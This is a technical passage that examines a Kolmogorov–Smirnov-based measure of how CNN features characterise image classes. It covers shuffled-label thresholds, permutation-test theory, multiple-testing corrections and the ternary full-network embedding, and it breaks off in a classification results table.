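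A large number of negative values is therefore poor evidence that absence is a strong marker. Most of the ninety values of −0.10 would mean only that the feature responds to something else. The group goes further, describing fully connected features as either characteristic of a class or irrelevant to it, with absence mattering mainly in the convolutional layers. This fits badly with the bird and thistle examples, whose three units all come from fc7. More accurately, strong absence is uncommon in the fully connected layers but can be informative where it occurs.

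The "no overlap" label is doubtful for mit67, because ImageNet also has classes for greenhouses, libraries and several kinds of shop. The symmetric distribution for mit67 therefore can't show how features behave without any overlap. The wood dataset is a clearer example of no overlap, though it has only seven classes.

Food101 is the most unusual dataset in these layers. Nearly 8% of its feature–class pairs fall into a single narrow bin near zero, and very few are close to −1 or +1. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give its mean absolute D as 0.15. The original explanation is that dishes vary greatly, so two Caesar salads may contain different ingredients in different arrangements and activate different features. Food101 also has the most images per class, which reduces how far chance can push values from zero. Catsdogs, which has the second most images per class, has no similar spike, but all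 its classes occur in ImageNet. No dataset in the survey combines very large classes, full overlap with ImageNet and highly variable content, so the survey cannot show how much each contributes.

### The same datasets with a network trained on scenes

Datasets differ in many ways besides their overlap with ImageNet, so comparing them can only suggest that overlap is responsible. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also made a better-controlled comparison by measuring D again on ten of the datasets with a VGG16 network trained on Places2, a collection of 1.8 million photographs labelled by type of scene. This changed the source task but kept the architecture, images and class sizes the same.

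The convolutional results barely changed. From the first layer to the end of the third block, the distributions looked practically the same, and the peculiarities of wood and flowers102 remained. The fully connected layers did change, in the way expected from the overlap between datasets. Mit67, which is close to Places2, now behaved as the datasets that overlap with ImageNet had under the ImageNet network. Stanforddogs and catsdogs no longer behaved that way. The images and labels were the same, so these differences must come from the network, most plausibly from what it learned to recognise. This is the survey's best evidence for a source-task effect, although it comes from only one network per source task.

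In fc6, the first fully connected layer, the values of the Places2 network moved much closer to zero for every dataset, and the reason remains unclear. The group suggests that recognising a scene requires combining information about many objects, and that fc6, where this happens, becomes extremely specific to the source task. This does not fully explain the result, because the values also moved closer to zero for mit67, whose classes are scenes too. The cause may be particular to this network, such as how it was trained. Testing a second network trained on Places2 would help settle this.

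### Two features at 0.3 against one at 0.5

Classifiers often perform better with features from fully connected layers than with features from convolutional layers, even on datasets where more of the fully connected features have D values near zero. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues explain this by saying that a feature's usefulness grows faster than its D, so two features with a D of 0.3 are together less useful than one with a D of 0.5. They give no derivation, but the claim is easy to test for normal distributions.

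A D of 0.3 corresponds to a shift d of 0.77 standard deviations, from D = 2Φ(d/2) − 1. Suppose that two such features are independent, both within the class and within the rest of the dataset. The best way to combine them is to add them. The sum has twice the shift but only √2 times the standard deviation, so its shift is √2 × 0.77 = 1.09 standard deviations. This gives

D = 2Φ(1.09/2) − 1 ≈ 0.41.

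The pair falls short of 0.5, as the group says. Three features at 0.3 reach 0.495, so it takes four to beat a single feature at 0.5. The squared shifts of independent features add up, so one can calculate how many weak features match one strong one.

| D of one feature | Shift d | d² | Independent features at D = 0.2 with the same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 2.3 |
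| 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.82 | 7.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 4.30 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 3.29 | 10.8 | 42 |

But the claim is not true of all features. Suppose two independent features each exceed some threshold on 30% of the images of a class and never on any other image, so each has a D of 0.3. A detector that flags an image when either feature exceeds its threshold catches 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of the class with no false alarms. The pair therefore scores 0.51, slightly higher than a single feature with a D of 0.5.

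If the two normal features have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the pair reaches only 0.34. Features that respond to similar things, like the plant features that mark greenhouses, are likely to be correlated.

In the fully connected layers, a few strong features can make up for many useless ones. On some datasets, these layers have a slightly higher and longer positive tail than the convolutional layers. By the calculation, one feature at 0.9 in that tail is worth about 42 independent features at 0.2. On wood and flowers102, however, the survey found more discriminative power in the convolutional features.

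The tail is probably not the only reason for the better classifiers. The distributions give percentages, which represent more features in a fully connected layer, with 4,096 features, than in even the largest convolutional layers, with 512. If one per cent of the features in a layer are strong markers of a class, that is about 41 features in fc7 and 5 in the last convolutional layer. A classifier can also use combinations of features that look uninformative one at a time. The group did not vary these factors separately, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

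### Newer and larger networks

VGG16 and VGG19 are versions of the same design. In 2019, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues still listed other kinds of CNN as an open question. Later research has examined depth and source task in vision transformers, mostly by training classifiers on whole layers.

*Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest parallel to the source-task effect. The study used 11 benchmarks to test each layer of one vision transformer, which had 86 million parameters and was trained on a large version of ImageNet. The last layers performed worse the more the target images differed from the training images, while intermediate layers declined less. Further training on each target dataset made the last layers the best again. As in the Places2 comparison, what the network had learned to recognise mattered most near its output.

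Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, extended this to 15 models and 18 datasets, including flowers, pets, food and textures. For each dataset, they compared the final layer's output, which is the usual choice, with the best layer and component they could find. The best choice had a larger advantage on harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between advantage and difficulty. Part of this is unavoidable, because they defined difficulty by the final layer's error, and a dataset with almost no errors leaves little to gain. In a separate test that partly avoids this problem, the best layer moved towards the input as they corrupted images more severely.

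Food-101 also looks more tractable in this study. A classifier on the final layer of DINOv3, a recent model trained without labels, identified 93.8% of the test images correctly. A good network can therefore tell the dishes apart, even if variation between them keeps single features from characterising them.

Mohan and Naganoor (2026), in *IRIS*, surveyed single units in transformers for a different property, a preference for edges at a particular angle. Units with this preference became more common in early and middle layers during training, while deeper layers lost it. The division between general early features and specialised late ones thus seems to extend beyond CNNs.

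The effect of model size on interpretability is less clear. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 human responses on 767 units from nine models and found that neither a larger model nor a larger training set made units easier to interpret. The newest models seemed harder to interpret than older ones.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. It separates "Rosetta neurons", which have a close counterpart in an independently trained model, from the rest. Two neurons are counterparts if each is the other's best match by correlation over the same images. In vision models from 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of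 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by about 60%.

GPT-5.4 judged each neuron's selectivity by looking at the 20 images that activated the neuron most and deciding whether a single visual feature explained them. As model size increased, the share of Rosetta neurons that passed this test rose, while the share of other neurons that passed fell. GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge, and in a check on unseen images it correctly predicted whether a neuron would respond 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second measure, based on how heavy the tails of a neuron's activation distribution are, gave similar trends.

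An average over all neurons could hide these opposite trends, which may be why the 2023 study found no improvement. The pattern did not hold in DINOv3, where the number of Rosetta neurons did not rise steadily with model size. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because its training method constrains the intermediate layers.

If selectivity for visual features carries over to classes, larger networks should have more extreme values of D in a small group of features and more values near zero in the rest. None of these studies tests this prediction, because none computes a signed score for each unit and class. The GPT-5.4 test also uses only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, so it would miss a neuron whose inactivity characterises a class.

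Many transformers replace ReLU with GELU, which turns a slightly negative sum into a small negative number and a very negative sum into almost zero. A unit can therefore have a higher activation on images that suppress it strongly than on images that suppress it a little. Since D depends on the order of the activations, it would be safer to compute it from the sums before GELU.

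## Shuffled labels, chance and the three sets of features

Any 100 images in a dataset differ a little from the other 6,600, so a feature that has nothing to do with a class still gets a D above or below zero. To call a feature–class pair characteristic, we need to know how far D gets from zero by chance. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimated this by shuffling the class labels and measuring D again.

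### The shuffled-label control

The group reassigned the labels at random, keeping the size of each class. In mit67, for instance, the label "greenhouse" went to 100 photographs drawn from all 67 kinds of room. A feature can characterise such a class only by chance. Because each image keeps its own activations, the shuffled data have the same zeros and the same correlations between features as the real data.

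For each class, real or shuffled, the group counted the features with D above x and plotted the count as x rose from 0 to 1. For most shuffled classes, the count reached zero somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. For real classes, it reached zero no earlier than about 0.4, and for some only at 0.9. Every class in the eleven datasets has at least a few features that are stronger on it than chance would explain, though some classes have many more than others. These counts combine all layers, so they are not enough to support the paper's conclusion that every class has such features in every layer.

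### Choosing the two thresholds

Let N_c(x) be the number of features with D(f,c) above x under the real labels, and N′_c(x) the same number under the shuffled labels. For a dataset with C classes, the average excess is

E(x) = (1/C) Σ N_c(x) − (1/C) Σ N′_c(x).

The positive threshold, t+, is the value of x between 0 and 1 that makes E(x) largest. The negative threshold, t−, comes from the same calculation with features whose D lies below a negative x. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe this step as a second KS comparison, between the D values from real labels and those from shuffled labels.

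| Dataset | t− | t+ | Excess per class at t− | Excess per class at t+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food101 | −0.062 | 0.072 | 4,075 | 3,555 |
| caltech256 | −0.096 | 0.112 | 5,172 | 3,813 |
| mit67 | −0.106 | 0.123 | 3,745 | 3,269 |
| imagenet | −0.121 | 0.150 | 4,368 | 3,100 |
| wood | −0.156 | 0.176 | 2,901 | 3,087 |
| cub200 | −0.155 | 0.185 | 2,417 | 2,289 |

Raising x slightly removes a few pairs from both counts. If more of the removed pairs come from the shuffled data than from the real data, E(x) goes up. So t+ is the point beyond which real labels produce more pairs than shuffled labels do. It balances losing information against admitting noise, and does not correspond to any fixed significance level.

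In all eleven datasets, t− is closer to zero than t+. This is probably because real negative values tend to be more numerous and smaller in magnitude than real positive ones, at least in the fully connected layers, so they start to outnumber chance values at a point nearer to zero.

### Sorting pairs into three sets

A pair is characteristic by presence if its D is above t+, characteristic by absence if its D is below t−, and uncharacteristic otherwise. The full-network embedding also uses separate thresholds on the activations of single images. The following pairs are invented, but the thresholds are those of mit67.

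| Feature responds to | Class | D | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| foliage | greenhouse | +0.62 | characteristic by presence |
| foliage | operating room | −0.24 | characteristic by absence |
| foliage | bakery | −0.08 | uncharacteristic |
| vertical edges | library | +0.115 | uncharacteristic |
| vertical edges | bowling alley | −0.115 | characteristic by absence |

The two vertical-edge pairs have equally large values but fall into different sets, because t+ and t− are not symmetric. A pair's set also depends on the dataset. A D of +0.10 is uncharacteristic in mit67 but characteristic by presence in food101, where the classes are larger and chance produces smaller values.

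The thresholds admit features that only weakly distinguish a class. If activations were normally distributed with equal spread, a D of 0.123 would correspond to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations, and a D of 0.072 to a shift of less than 0.2. A "characteristic" feature therefore behaves somewhat differently on a class, but on its own it may be nearly useless for recognising that class.

Conversely, an uncharacteristic pair may have a real difference that is too small to distinguish from noise. A feature that shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation on one ImageNet class has a true D of about 0.10, below the threshold of 0.150 for classes of 50 images.

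### Predicting the thresholds from images per class

In the original study, the thresholds depended mostly on the number of images per class. A logarithmic curve accounted for 82% of the variation in t+ and 84% in t−. In their 2019 follow-up, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried to predict the thresholds well enough to make shuffling unnecessary.

They first checked whether one shuffle is enough by repeating it 21 times on four target tasks and recalculating both thresholds each time. The standard deviations were about one per cent of the threshold or less. For example, t+ for mit67 averaged 0.119 with a standard deviation of 0.0005. This stability is plausible because each threshold in these tasks summarises close to a million pairs or more. They did not test wood, which has only seven classes, so one unlucky shuffle could matter more there.

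The group then split ten datasets into 21 target tasks by treating training, validation and test images as separate tasks where possible. Class sizes ranged from 10 to 250 images on average. They fitted the curve

t = a + b / ln(images per class)

separately for t+ and t−, and for three networks: VGG16 and VGG19 trained on ImageNet, and VGG16 trained on Places2. They measured the fit with R², the share of variation that the curve explains, predicting each task from a curve fitted to the others.

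| Tasks and network | R² for t− | R² for t+ |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, VGG16 (ImageNet) | 0.944 | 0.962 |
| All tasks, VGG19 (ImageNet) | 0.920 | 0.935 |
| All tasks, VGG16 (Places2) | 0.936 | 0.950 |
| Balanced tasks only, VGG16 (ImageNet) | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Subsets of mit67, VGG16 (ImageNet) | 0.986 | 0.990 |

The mit67 subsets provide the cleanest test, because the number of images per class varies from 10 to 100 in steps of 10 while the classes and the network stay the same. The thresholds still followed the curve closely, so class size affects them directly, and the relationship is not just due to some other difference between datasets.

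Unequal class sizes caused most of the remaining error. Excluding five tasks with very uneven classes raised R² above 0.99. In caltech101, where some classes have 31 images and others 800, shuffling gave a t+ of 0.162 but the curve predicted 0.132. Using the predicted thresholds instead of those from shuffling would move 7.7% of caltech101's pairs to a different set, compared with 10% in wood and less than 2.5% in most balanced tasks.

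The two studies report different values of t+ for some datasets. The original gives 0.185 for cub200 and 0.115 for catsdogs, whereas the follow-up gives 0.149 and 0.093 for the full datasets. The original values are much closer to the follow-up's values for training images alone, 0.195 and 0.122. Perhaps the original thresholds for these datasets came from the training images, although the original paper describes merging the splits. This would also help explain why the original's curve fitted less well.

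### Why chance rarely gives a D near zero

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspected that such a close fit reflected a mathematical relationship. Sampling theory supplies one.

As we go through all the images in a dataset from lowest to highest activation on one feature, the gap F_out − F_in rises by 1/n₂ at each image outside the class and falls by 1/n₁ at each image in the class, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images in and outside the class. The gap starts and ends at zero, and D is the farthest it gets from zero. After shuffling, every order of inner and outer labels is equally likely, so the gap follows a random walk. Such a walk rarely stays close to zero throughout, so chance seldom produces a tiny D.

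For small groups, we can count every possible way to assign the labels. In the earlier foliage example, five greenhouses and ten other rooms gave a D of 0.7. There are 3,003 ways to assign five greenhouse labels to 15 images, and 91 of them give a D of 0.7 or more, so a D this high would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 100 images per class, as in mit67, getting a D of 0.7 by chance is practically impossible.

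Statisticians call this a permutation test. Viehmann (2021), in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values*, gives an efficient way to count the orders for larger groups. When there are too many to count, a random selection of them is enough. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) notes that this version also works for small samples and for non-continuous values, such as activations with many exact zeros.

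For large groups there is a simpler approximation. Define the effective sample size as

n = n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂).

In mit67 this is 100 × 6,600 / 6,700, or 98.5. With many classes, n is only slightly smaller than the number of images in the class, because the outer class is so large that it adds little noise. Smirnov showed that, for continuous values, the chance distribution of √n |D| approaches a fixed curve, the Kolmogorov distribution:

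P(√n |D| ≥ x) ≈ 2 [exp(−2x²) − exp(−8x²) + exp(−18x²) − …].

Neither the feature nor the network appears in this formula, which explains why the follow-up found almost the same threshold curves for all three networks. The approximation can be poor in small samples, as *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) warns, but the permutation test remains exact.

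The documentation of Boost, a collection of C++ libraries, gives the mean of the Kolmogorov distribution as √(π/2) × ln 2 / √n, or about 0.87/√n. Its variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.26/√n. *A Random Number Generator for the Kolmogorov Distribution* (2022) also presents another form of the distribution that is more convenient for values near zero. Using that form, the probability that |D| is below 0.5/√n is 3.6%.

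| Dataset | Images per class | Average chance \|D\| | 3.6% of chance pairs are below | 5% of chance pairs are above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imagenet | 50 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| mit67 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| food101 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

If the labels of mit67 were unrelated to its images, about 91% of its pairs would still have an absolute D between 0.05 and 0.14. Half of these would be positive and half negative, so a histogram would show two humps, with peaks at about −0.07 and +0.07 and almost nothing between them. The longer tail of each hump would point away from zero, as in the real data.

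The scarcity of values near zero is therefore not evidence that most features are discriminative, although the original study took it as such. The comparison with shuffled labels does show that many of the differences are real, because the humps for the real labels extend much further than chance allows.

Average values of |D| are also hard to interpret without the average expected by chance. Food101's average of 0.15 is low but about 2.7 times its chance average, whereas an average of 0.2 in mit67 would be only about 2.3 times its chance average. In the training split of flowers102, which has ten images per class, chance produces an average above 0.25.

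### How much noise the thresholds let through

Chance values shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of images per class, so multiplying a threshold by √n shows how strict it is relative to the noise. The probability that the positive gap exceeds M/√n by chance is about exp(−2M²), and the same holds for the negative gap. *On the one dimensional Euclidean matching problem* (2014) gives this formula for the Brownian bridge, the continuous limit of the random walk.

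The table applies the formula to thresholds from the follow-up. The percentages are calculations, not measurements from either study, and they assume independent images and continuous activations.

| Task | Images per class | t+ × √images | Chance pairs above t+ | \|t−\| × √images | Chance pairs below t− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flowers102, training | 10 | 1.02 | 13% | 0.89 | 20% |
| cub200, training | 30 | 1.06 | 10% | 0.95 | 16% |
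| textures, training | 40 | 1.10 | 9% | 0.97 | 15% |
| mit67, all | 100 | 1.21 | 5% | 1.11 | 9% |
| catsdogs, all | 199 | 1.30 | 3% | 1.16 | 7% |
| food101, test | 250 | 1.21 | 5% | 1.10 | 9% |

Across the balanced tasks, roughly 3 to 13% of chance pairs would count as characteristic by presence, and 7 to 20% as characteristic by absence. The absence set is consistently noisier, so equally reliable evidence for presence and absence would need a t− at least as far from zero as t+.

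The products mostly rise with class size. As the noise shrinks, real differences become larger relative to it, and the point where they begin to outnumber chance values also moves outward relative to it. A curve of the form constant/√n would therefore not fit the thresholds exactly.

The logarithmic curve fits well between 10 and 100 images per class but is less reliable for larger classes. It predicts a t+ of 0.094 for food101, where shuffling gave 0.077. The follow-up treats food101 as an outlier because its features are weak, but the shape of the curve may be part of the cause. Scaling the mit67 threshold by the square root of class size gives 0.076 for food101, almost exactly the observed value, and the curve is also too high for the full catsdogs dataset, at 0.101 against 0.093.

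The gap widens beyond the tested range. The follow-up's predictions imply that t+ is about −0.072 + 0.914/ln(images per class). For 1,300 images per class, roughly the size of an ImageNet training class, this gives 0.056, while products between 1.0 and 1.3 would give only 0.028 to 0.036. Shuffling the labels again would be safer than extrapolating the curve.

The same theory explains the errors from class imbalance. The chance values for each class depend on 1/√n, where n is the number of images in the class, and small classes raise the average of 1/√n more than large ones lower it. For example, two classes of 20 and 180 images have an average 1/√n of about 0.15, compared with 0.10 for two classes of 100. A formula based on the average class size will therefore set the threshold too low.

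A single threshold for the whole dataset is also much easier to exceed by chance in small classes than in large ones. In wood, about 40% of chance pairs would exceed the t+ of 0.176 in the class with 14 images, but only about 0.1% would in the class with 179. A long list of features characteristic of the smallest class would therefore mean little. Separate thresholds for each class would solve this, and the formula makes them easy to calculate.

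Ties make large chance values less likely, so the formula overstates the noise for a unit that is zero on most images. Shuffling handles this case correctly because it uses the actual activations. But neither method accounts for near-duplicate images. If the 100 images in each mit67 class were 50 pairs of almost identical photographs, the true average chance |D| would be about 0.12, as high as t+. Shuffling the labels image by image would separate the duplicates and miss this extra noise. Giving related images the same label in each shuffle would avoid this.

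### How many pairs pass

According to the text of the original study, about 3,300 of the 12,416 features remain for t− and 4,000 for t+. These numbers appear to be swapped, because the averages in the study's table are 3,266 for t+ and 4,073 for t−. They are also excesses over the shuffled data, so the total number of features that pass is larger.

For mit67, the formula gives an estimate of roughly 600 features per class above t+ by chance and 1,400 below t−. Adding the excesses of 3,269 and 3,745 gives about 3,900 features characteristic by presence and 5,100 by absence. Together these make up a little over 70% of the features for an average class, and the rest are uncharacteristic.

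The excess also sets a minimum on the number of real differences. Pairs with no real difference pass about as often as shuffled pairs, so on average they contribute nothing to the excess. Each pair with a real difference contributes at most one. The two excesses add up to 7,339 features per class on average, so at least 59% of pairs reflect a real difference between the class and the rest, averaged over the eleven datasets. The minimum ranges from 38% in cub200, where small classes make differences hard to detect, to 72% in caltech256.

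The claim that most features carry some information about most classes thus has reasonable support, though the differences may be small and the figure for cub200 is inconclusive. A real difference may also have nothing to do with the object itself. If photographs of one class tend to be darker or more blurred than the rest, a feature that responds to brightness or blur will pass.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also compared the share of pairs that pass in different layers. In the datasets whose classes all occur in ImageNet, convolutional and fully connected layers lost similar shares. In the other datasets, the fully connected layers lost a larger share. This supports the view that late features are more specialised for the source task. The shuffled labels provide a baseline for this comparison that the histograms alone lack.

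### Testing thousands of features at once

The thresholds work reasonably well for describing a whole dataset, but a claim about one particular feature needs stronger evidence. If we tested each of mit67's 831,872 pairs at the usual 5% level, we would expect about 42,000 positive results even with meaningless labels. Choosing the ten most extreme values for illustration makes the problem worse, because among so many values some will be extreme by chance.

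There are two common standards for this. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false results among those reported. The family-wise error rate is the probability of reporting at least one false result, which is a much stricter standard.

Shuffling the labels gives a simple estimate of the share of false results. In mit67, about 2,000 (22%) of the 9,000 features that pass for an average class could be due to chance. The true share should be lower, because this estimate assumes that no pair has a real difference. Moving both thresholds to ±0.2 would reduce the number of features expected to pass by chance to about nine per class. If a thousand features still passed, fewer than one per cent of them would be false.

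A more formal approach is to give each pair a q-value, the estimated false discovery rate if we report that pair and all stronger ones. Small classes complicate this because their p-values can take only certain values. *Improved q-values for discrete uniform and homogeneous tests* (2020) compares corrections for such p-values, including those from the KS test.

The simplest way to control the family-wise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For mit67 this gives a level of about 6 in 100 million, which corresponds to an absolute D of about 0.30. This threshold is far above t+, but the plant features that mark greenhouses probably exceed it by a wide margin. Checking such a small probability by plain shuffling would take many millions of shuffles. *Hash-augmented adaptive multilevel splitting Monte Carlo algorithm* (2026) develops another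 way to estimate permutation p-values and uses the one-sided KS statistic as one of its two examples.

The Westfall–Young method shuffles the labels of the whole dataset, records the largest score of any feature, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times, which avoids calculating tiny probabilities. The threshold is the value that the largest score exceeds in only 5% of the shuffles. Because each image keeps all its activations, the method accounts for correlations between features, whereas Bonferroni ignores them and is often stricter than necessary.

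*Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (Pellegrina and Vandin, 2024) presents a faster method, FSR, which also controls the family-wise error rate rather than the false discovery rate. FSR gives every image a new random label, finds the highest score in the resampled data, and repeats this about ten times. It then averages these maxima and adds a margin for sampling error, which guarantees that the probability of any false result is at most 5%.

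The score that FSR uses is closely related to D. For a condition such as "the unit's activation is at least t", it takes the share of images that meet the condition and belong to the class, and subtracts the share expected if the two were independent. If p is the proportion of images in the class, this works out as

score = p(1 − p) × (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

At the best threshold, the score is therefore p(1 − p) times the largest positive gap. The condition "the activation is below t" gives the largest negative gap in the same way. For single units, FSR is in effect a signed KS test with a strict correction for multiple testing.

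Pellegrina and Vandin tested the method on a small CNN trained to recognise handwritten digits. Using 10,000 test images, they compared the activity of 676 units, which made up one activation map in the first convolutional layer, between the digits 1 and 7 and all other digits. Units along a central vertical strip were significantly active for 1 and 7, which consist of straight lines. Units in two rounded areas on either side of the strip, where other digits usually have curves, were significantly inactive.

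The guarantee makes FSR conservative. In this experiment its margins alone correspond to a D of about 0.10, while the average |D| that arises by chance with this many images is about 0.02. Pellegrina and Vandin likewise found that FSR had higher thresholds than a Westfall–Young method on the datasets where both finished, though FSR was about a hundred times faster. The speed matters most for patterns that combine conditions on several features. Ordinary shuffling is usually fast enough for testing one feature at a time.

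The digit experiment shows that absence is a statistically reliable marker of a class, but only absence at particular places in the image. All 676 units apply the same filter at different positions. Averaging over positions, as in the Barcelona study, would combine the active strip and the inactive areas beside it into one number, and the two effects could cancel out.

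## From class scores to activation values and classification

The three sets of feature–class pairs depend on labels, because computing D for greenhouses requires knowing which photographs show greenhouses. A new photograph has 12,416 activations but no label. In their companion paper, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used the sets to decide which activations on a single image should count as high and which as low. They then reduced every activation to −1, 0 or 1 and trained a classifier on these values. They call this description of an image the full-network embedding, because it draws on all the convolutional layers as well as fc6 and fc7.

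### Standardising each feature

Raw activations from different layers are not comparable. An activation of 3 might be unusually high for one channel and unusually low for a unit in another layer. The group therefore standardises each feature, using its mean and standard deviation over the training images of the target dataset:

z(f,i) = (a(f,i) − mean of f) / (standard deviation of f),

where a(f,i) is the activation of feature f on image i. A z of +2 means that the feature is two standard deviations above its own average in that dataset. Like D, z depends on the other images.

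The usual alternative, L2 normalisation, rescales each image's list of activations to length 1. It leaves the proportions between features unchanged, so features with large raw activations still dominate. The group found L2 normalisation competitive for a single layer but unsuitable for features from many layers.

### Two cut points from three sets

For mit67, cub200 and flowers102, the group calculated average standardised values for the pairs in each of the three sets. They appear to have used one number per pair, the mean z over the images of the class. Pairs characteristic by absence had low averages, pairs characteristic by presence had high ones, and uncharacteristic pairs lay in between.

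This result, which the paper calls a strong correlation between D and activation values, largely follows from how the presence set is selected. A pair enters the set because the feature tends to be higher on the class, so a high average is expected.

The group then used the KS statistic to set two cut points on these averages. The upper cut point, ft+, is the value at which the cumulative distributions of the uncharacteristic and presence averages are farthest apart. The lower one, ft−, separates the absence averages from the uncharacteristic ones in the same way.

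| Dataset | ft− | ft+ |
|---|---|---|
| mit67 | −0.23 | 0.14 |
| cub200 | −0.24 | 0.20 |
| flowers102 | −0.24 | 0.15 |
| Fixed rule for all datasets | −0.25 | 0.15 |

Because the values were so similar, the group adopted one fixed rule. A feature gets the code 1 on an image if z is above 0.15, −1 if z is below −0.25, and 0 otherwise. In the 2018 conference version, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compare this to reducing an image's colour depth so far that it looks something like a drawing.

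These cut points are easy to confuse with t+ and t−, the thresholds on D. In mit67, t+ is 0.123, a difference between two shares of images, while ft+ is 0.14 standard deviations. The follow-up by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also uses the codes −1, 0 and 1, but for feature–class pairs sorted by t+ and t−, whereas in the embedding the codes describe single images.

The cut points also come from averages, although the group applies them to single images. If a feature is unrelated to a class of 100 images, its mean z over the class still varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a mean of 0.14 is moderately unusual. The same value is ordinary for a single image, because z then has a standard deviation of 1.

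### One activation, one image, one class

In the earlier example of a foliage feature, with five greenhouses and ten other rooms, the feature's mean over all 15 images is 0.85 and its standard deviation is 0.67. D for greenhouses is +0.7.

| Image | Raw activation | Standardised activation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| greenhouse with least foliage | 0.6 | −0.38 | −1 |
| typical greenhouse | 1.4 | +0.82 | 1 |
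| room with no foliage | 0 | −1.28 | −1 |
| room with some foliage | 0.9 | +0.07 | 0 |
| room with most foliage | 1.9 | +1.57 | 1 |

The raw activation is the feature's response to one picture. The standardised activation measures that response relative to the rest of the dataset, without using labels. D uses labels and describes the whole class. One of the five greenhouses gets the code −1 even though the presence of foliage characterises greenhouses, and two of the ten other rooms get the code 1.

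A −1 on an image means only that the feature is below its average on that image. It does not show whether the feature is usually low for the image's class. Several of the group's papers still call such a feature "characteristic" or "significant" by its absence, using the terms for the class-level sets.

### What a threshold on D means in standard deviations

If activations are normally distributed with equal spread, the mit67 thresholds on D correspond to class means only about 0.31 standard deviations above the mean of the rest (t+) and 0.27 below it (t−).

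These shifts are small for a single image. A feature exactly at t+ would get the code 1 on about 56% of the images in the class and 44% of the others. The cut point of 0.15 is still a good choice for such a feature, because it lies almost exactly halfway between the two means, where the difference between these percentages is largest.

Real activations, however, are far from normally distributed. *Interpretable Measurement of CNN Deep Feature Density* (Chapman and Farvardin, 2024) measured activations at individual map positions in three CNNs. In VGG19, on images from ten ImageNet classes, the share of non-zero activations fell from 43% after the first block of layers to 9% after the last. In the two residual networks, it was a little over 50% in the last block. The non-zero activations fitted a normal curve poorly, and in the deeper layers they came close to an exponential distribution,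 in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare.

Averaging over positions and crops removes many of the zeros and makes the distributions less skewed. But a feature that responds to a rare object still has a long upper tail, which changes the conversion between D and standard deviations. The following table shows the mean shift at the two mit67 thresholds for three distribution shapes, in standard deviations of the outer class.

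| Distribution of activations | Shift at D = +0.123 | Shift at D = −0.106 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, class shifted | +0.31 | −0.27 |
| Exponential, class multiplied by a constant | +0.40 | −0.25 |
| Log-normal with a long tail, class multiplied by a constant | +0.20 | −0.11 |

The log-normal row assumes that the logarithms of the activations have a standard deviation of 1.5. A few huge activations then inflate the standard deviation of the activations themselves, so a change in the typical values looks small relative to it, but D is unaffected.

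A long tail can even give D and the mean opposite signs. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.2 on every image of a class, 0 on 95% of the other images and 10 on the remaining 5%. A threshold between 0 and 0.2 selects the whole class and only 5% of the other images, so D is +0.95. In a large dataset, though, the unit's mean is about 0.5 and its standard deviation about 2.2, so the class has a z of −0.14 and the images with an activation of 0 have a z of −0.23. Both values lie between the cut points and get the code 0, so this unit's code in the embedding can't distinguish the class from 95% of the other images, although its raw activation can.

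### How often each code occurs

The paper's descriptions of the codes as atypically low, typical and atypically high are misleading because the cut points are so close to the mean. Even for a normal distribution, about 40% of the values would get −1, 44% would get 1, and only 16% would count as typical.

*A Visual Distance for WordNet* (Pérez-Arnal, Vilalta and colleagues, 2018) counted the codes for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. About 68% were −1 (atypically low), 23% were 1 (atypically high) and 9% were 0 (typical). The proportions differed between convolutional and fully connected layers, but were similar across layers of the same type.

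A skewed distribution explains these numbers well. If a feature is zero on 60% of images and follows an exponential distribution on the rest, the fixed cut points assign −1 to 67% of images, 0 to 9% and 1 to 24%. Even if real features don't follow this model exactly, most images fall below the mean when a few large activations pull it up.

Very sparse features are an exception because they can never get the code −1. After ReLU no activation is below zero, so the lowest possible z is minus the mean divided by the standard deviation. In the same model, this minimum is above −0.25 when the feature is active on fewer than about 12% of images, so an activation of zero gets the code 0. Many zeros limit how negative D can be in a similar way.

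### Classification on nine datasets

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested the embedding on nine of the datasets from the survey, leaving out caltech256 and imagenet. They took the features from VGG16 trained on ImageNet, except for mit67, where they used the version trained on the Places2 scenes. They classified the images with a linear SVM that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. They left the SVM's main setting, C, which controls how closely it fits the training images, at the default of 1. They trained on ten crops of each image and labelled each test image by a vote over its ten crops.

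The baseline was the same SVM trained on L2-normalised activations of fc6 or fc7, which was the most common way of reusing a CNN at the time. The figures are average accuracies per class, in per cent.

| Dataset | fc6 | fc7 | Full-network embedding | Difference from fc6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mit67 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.6 | +3.6 |
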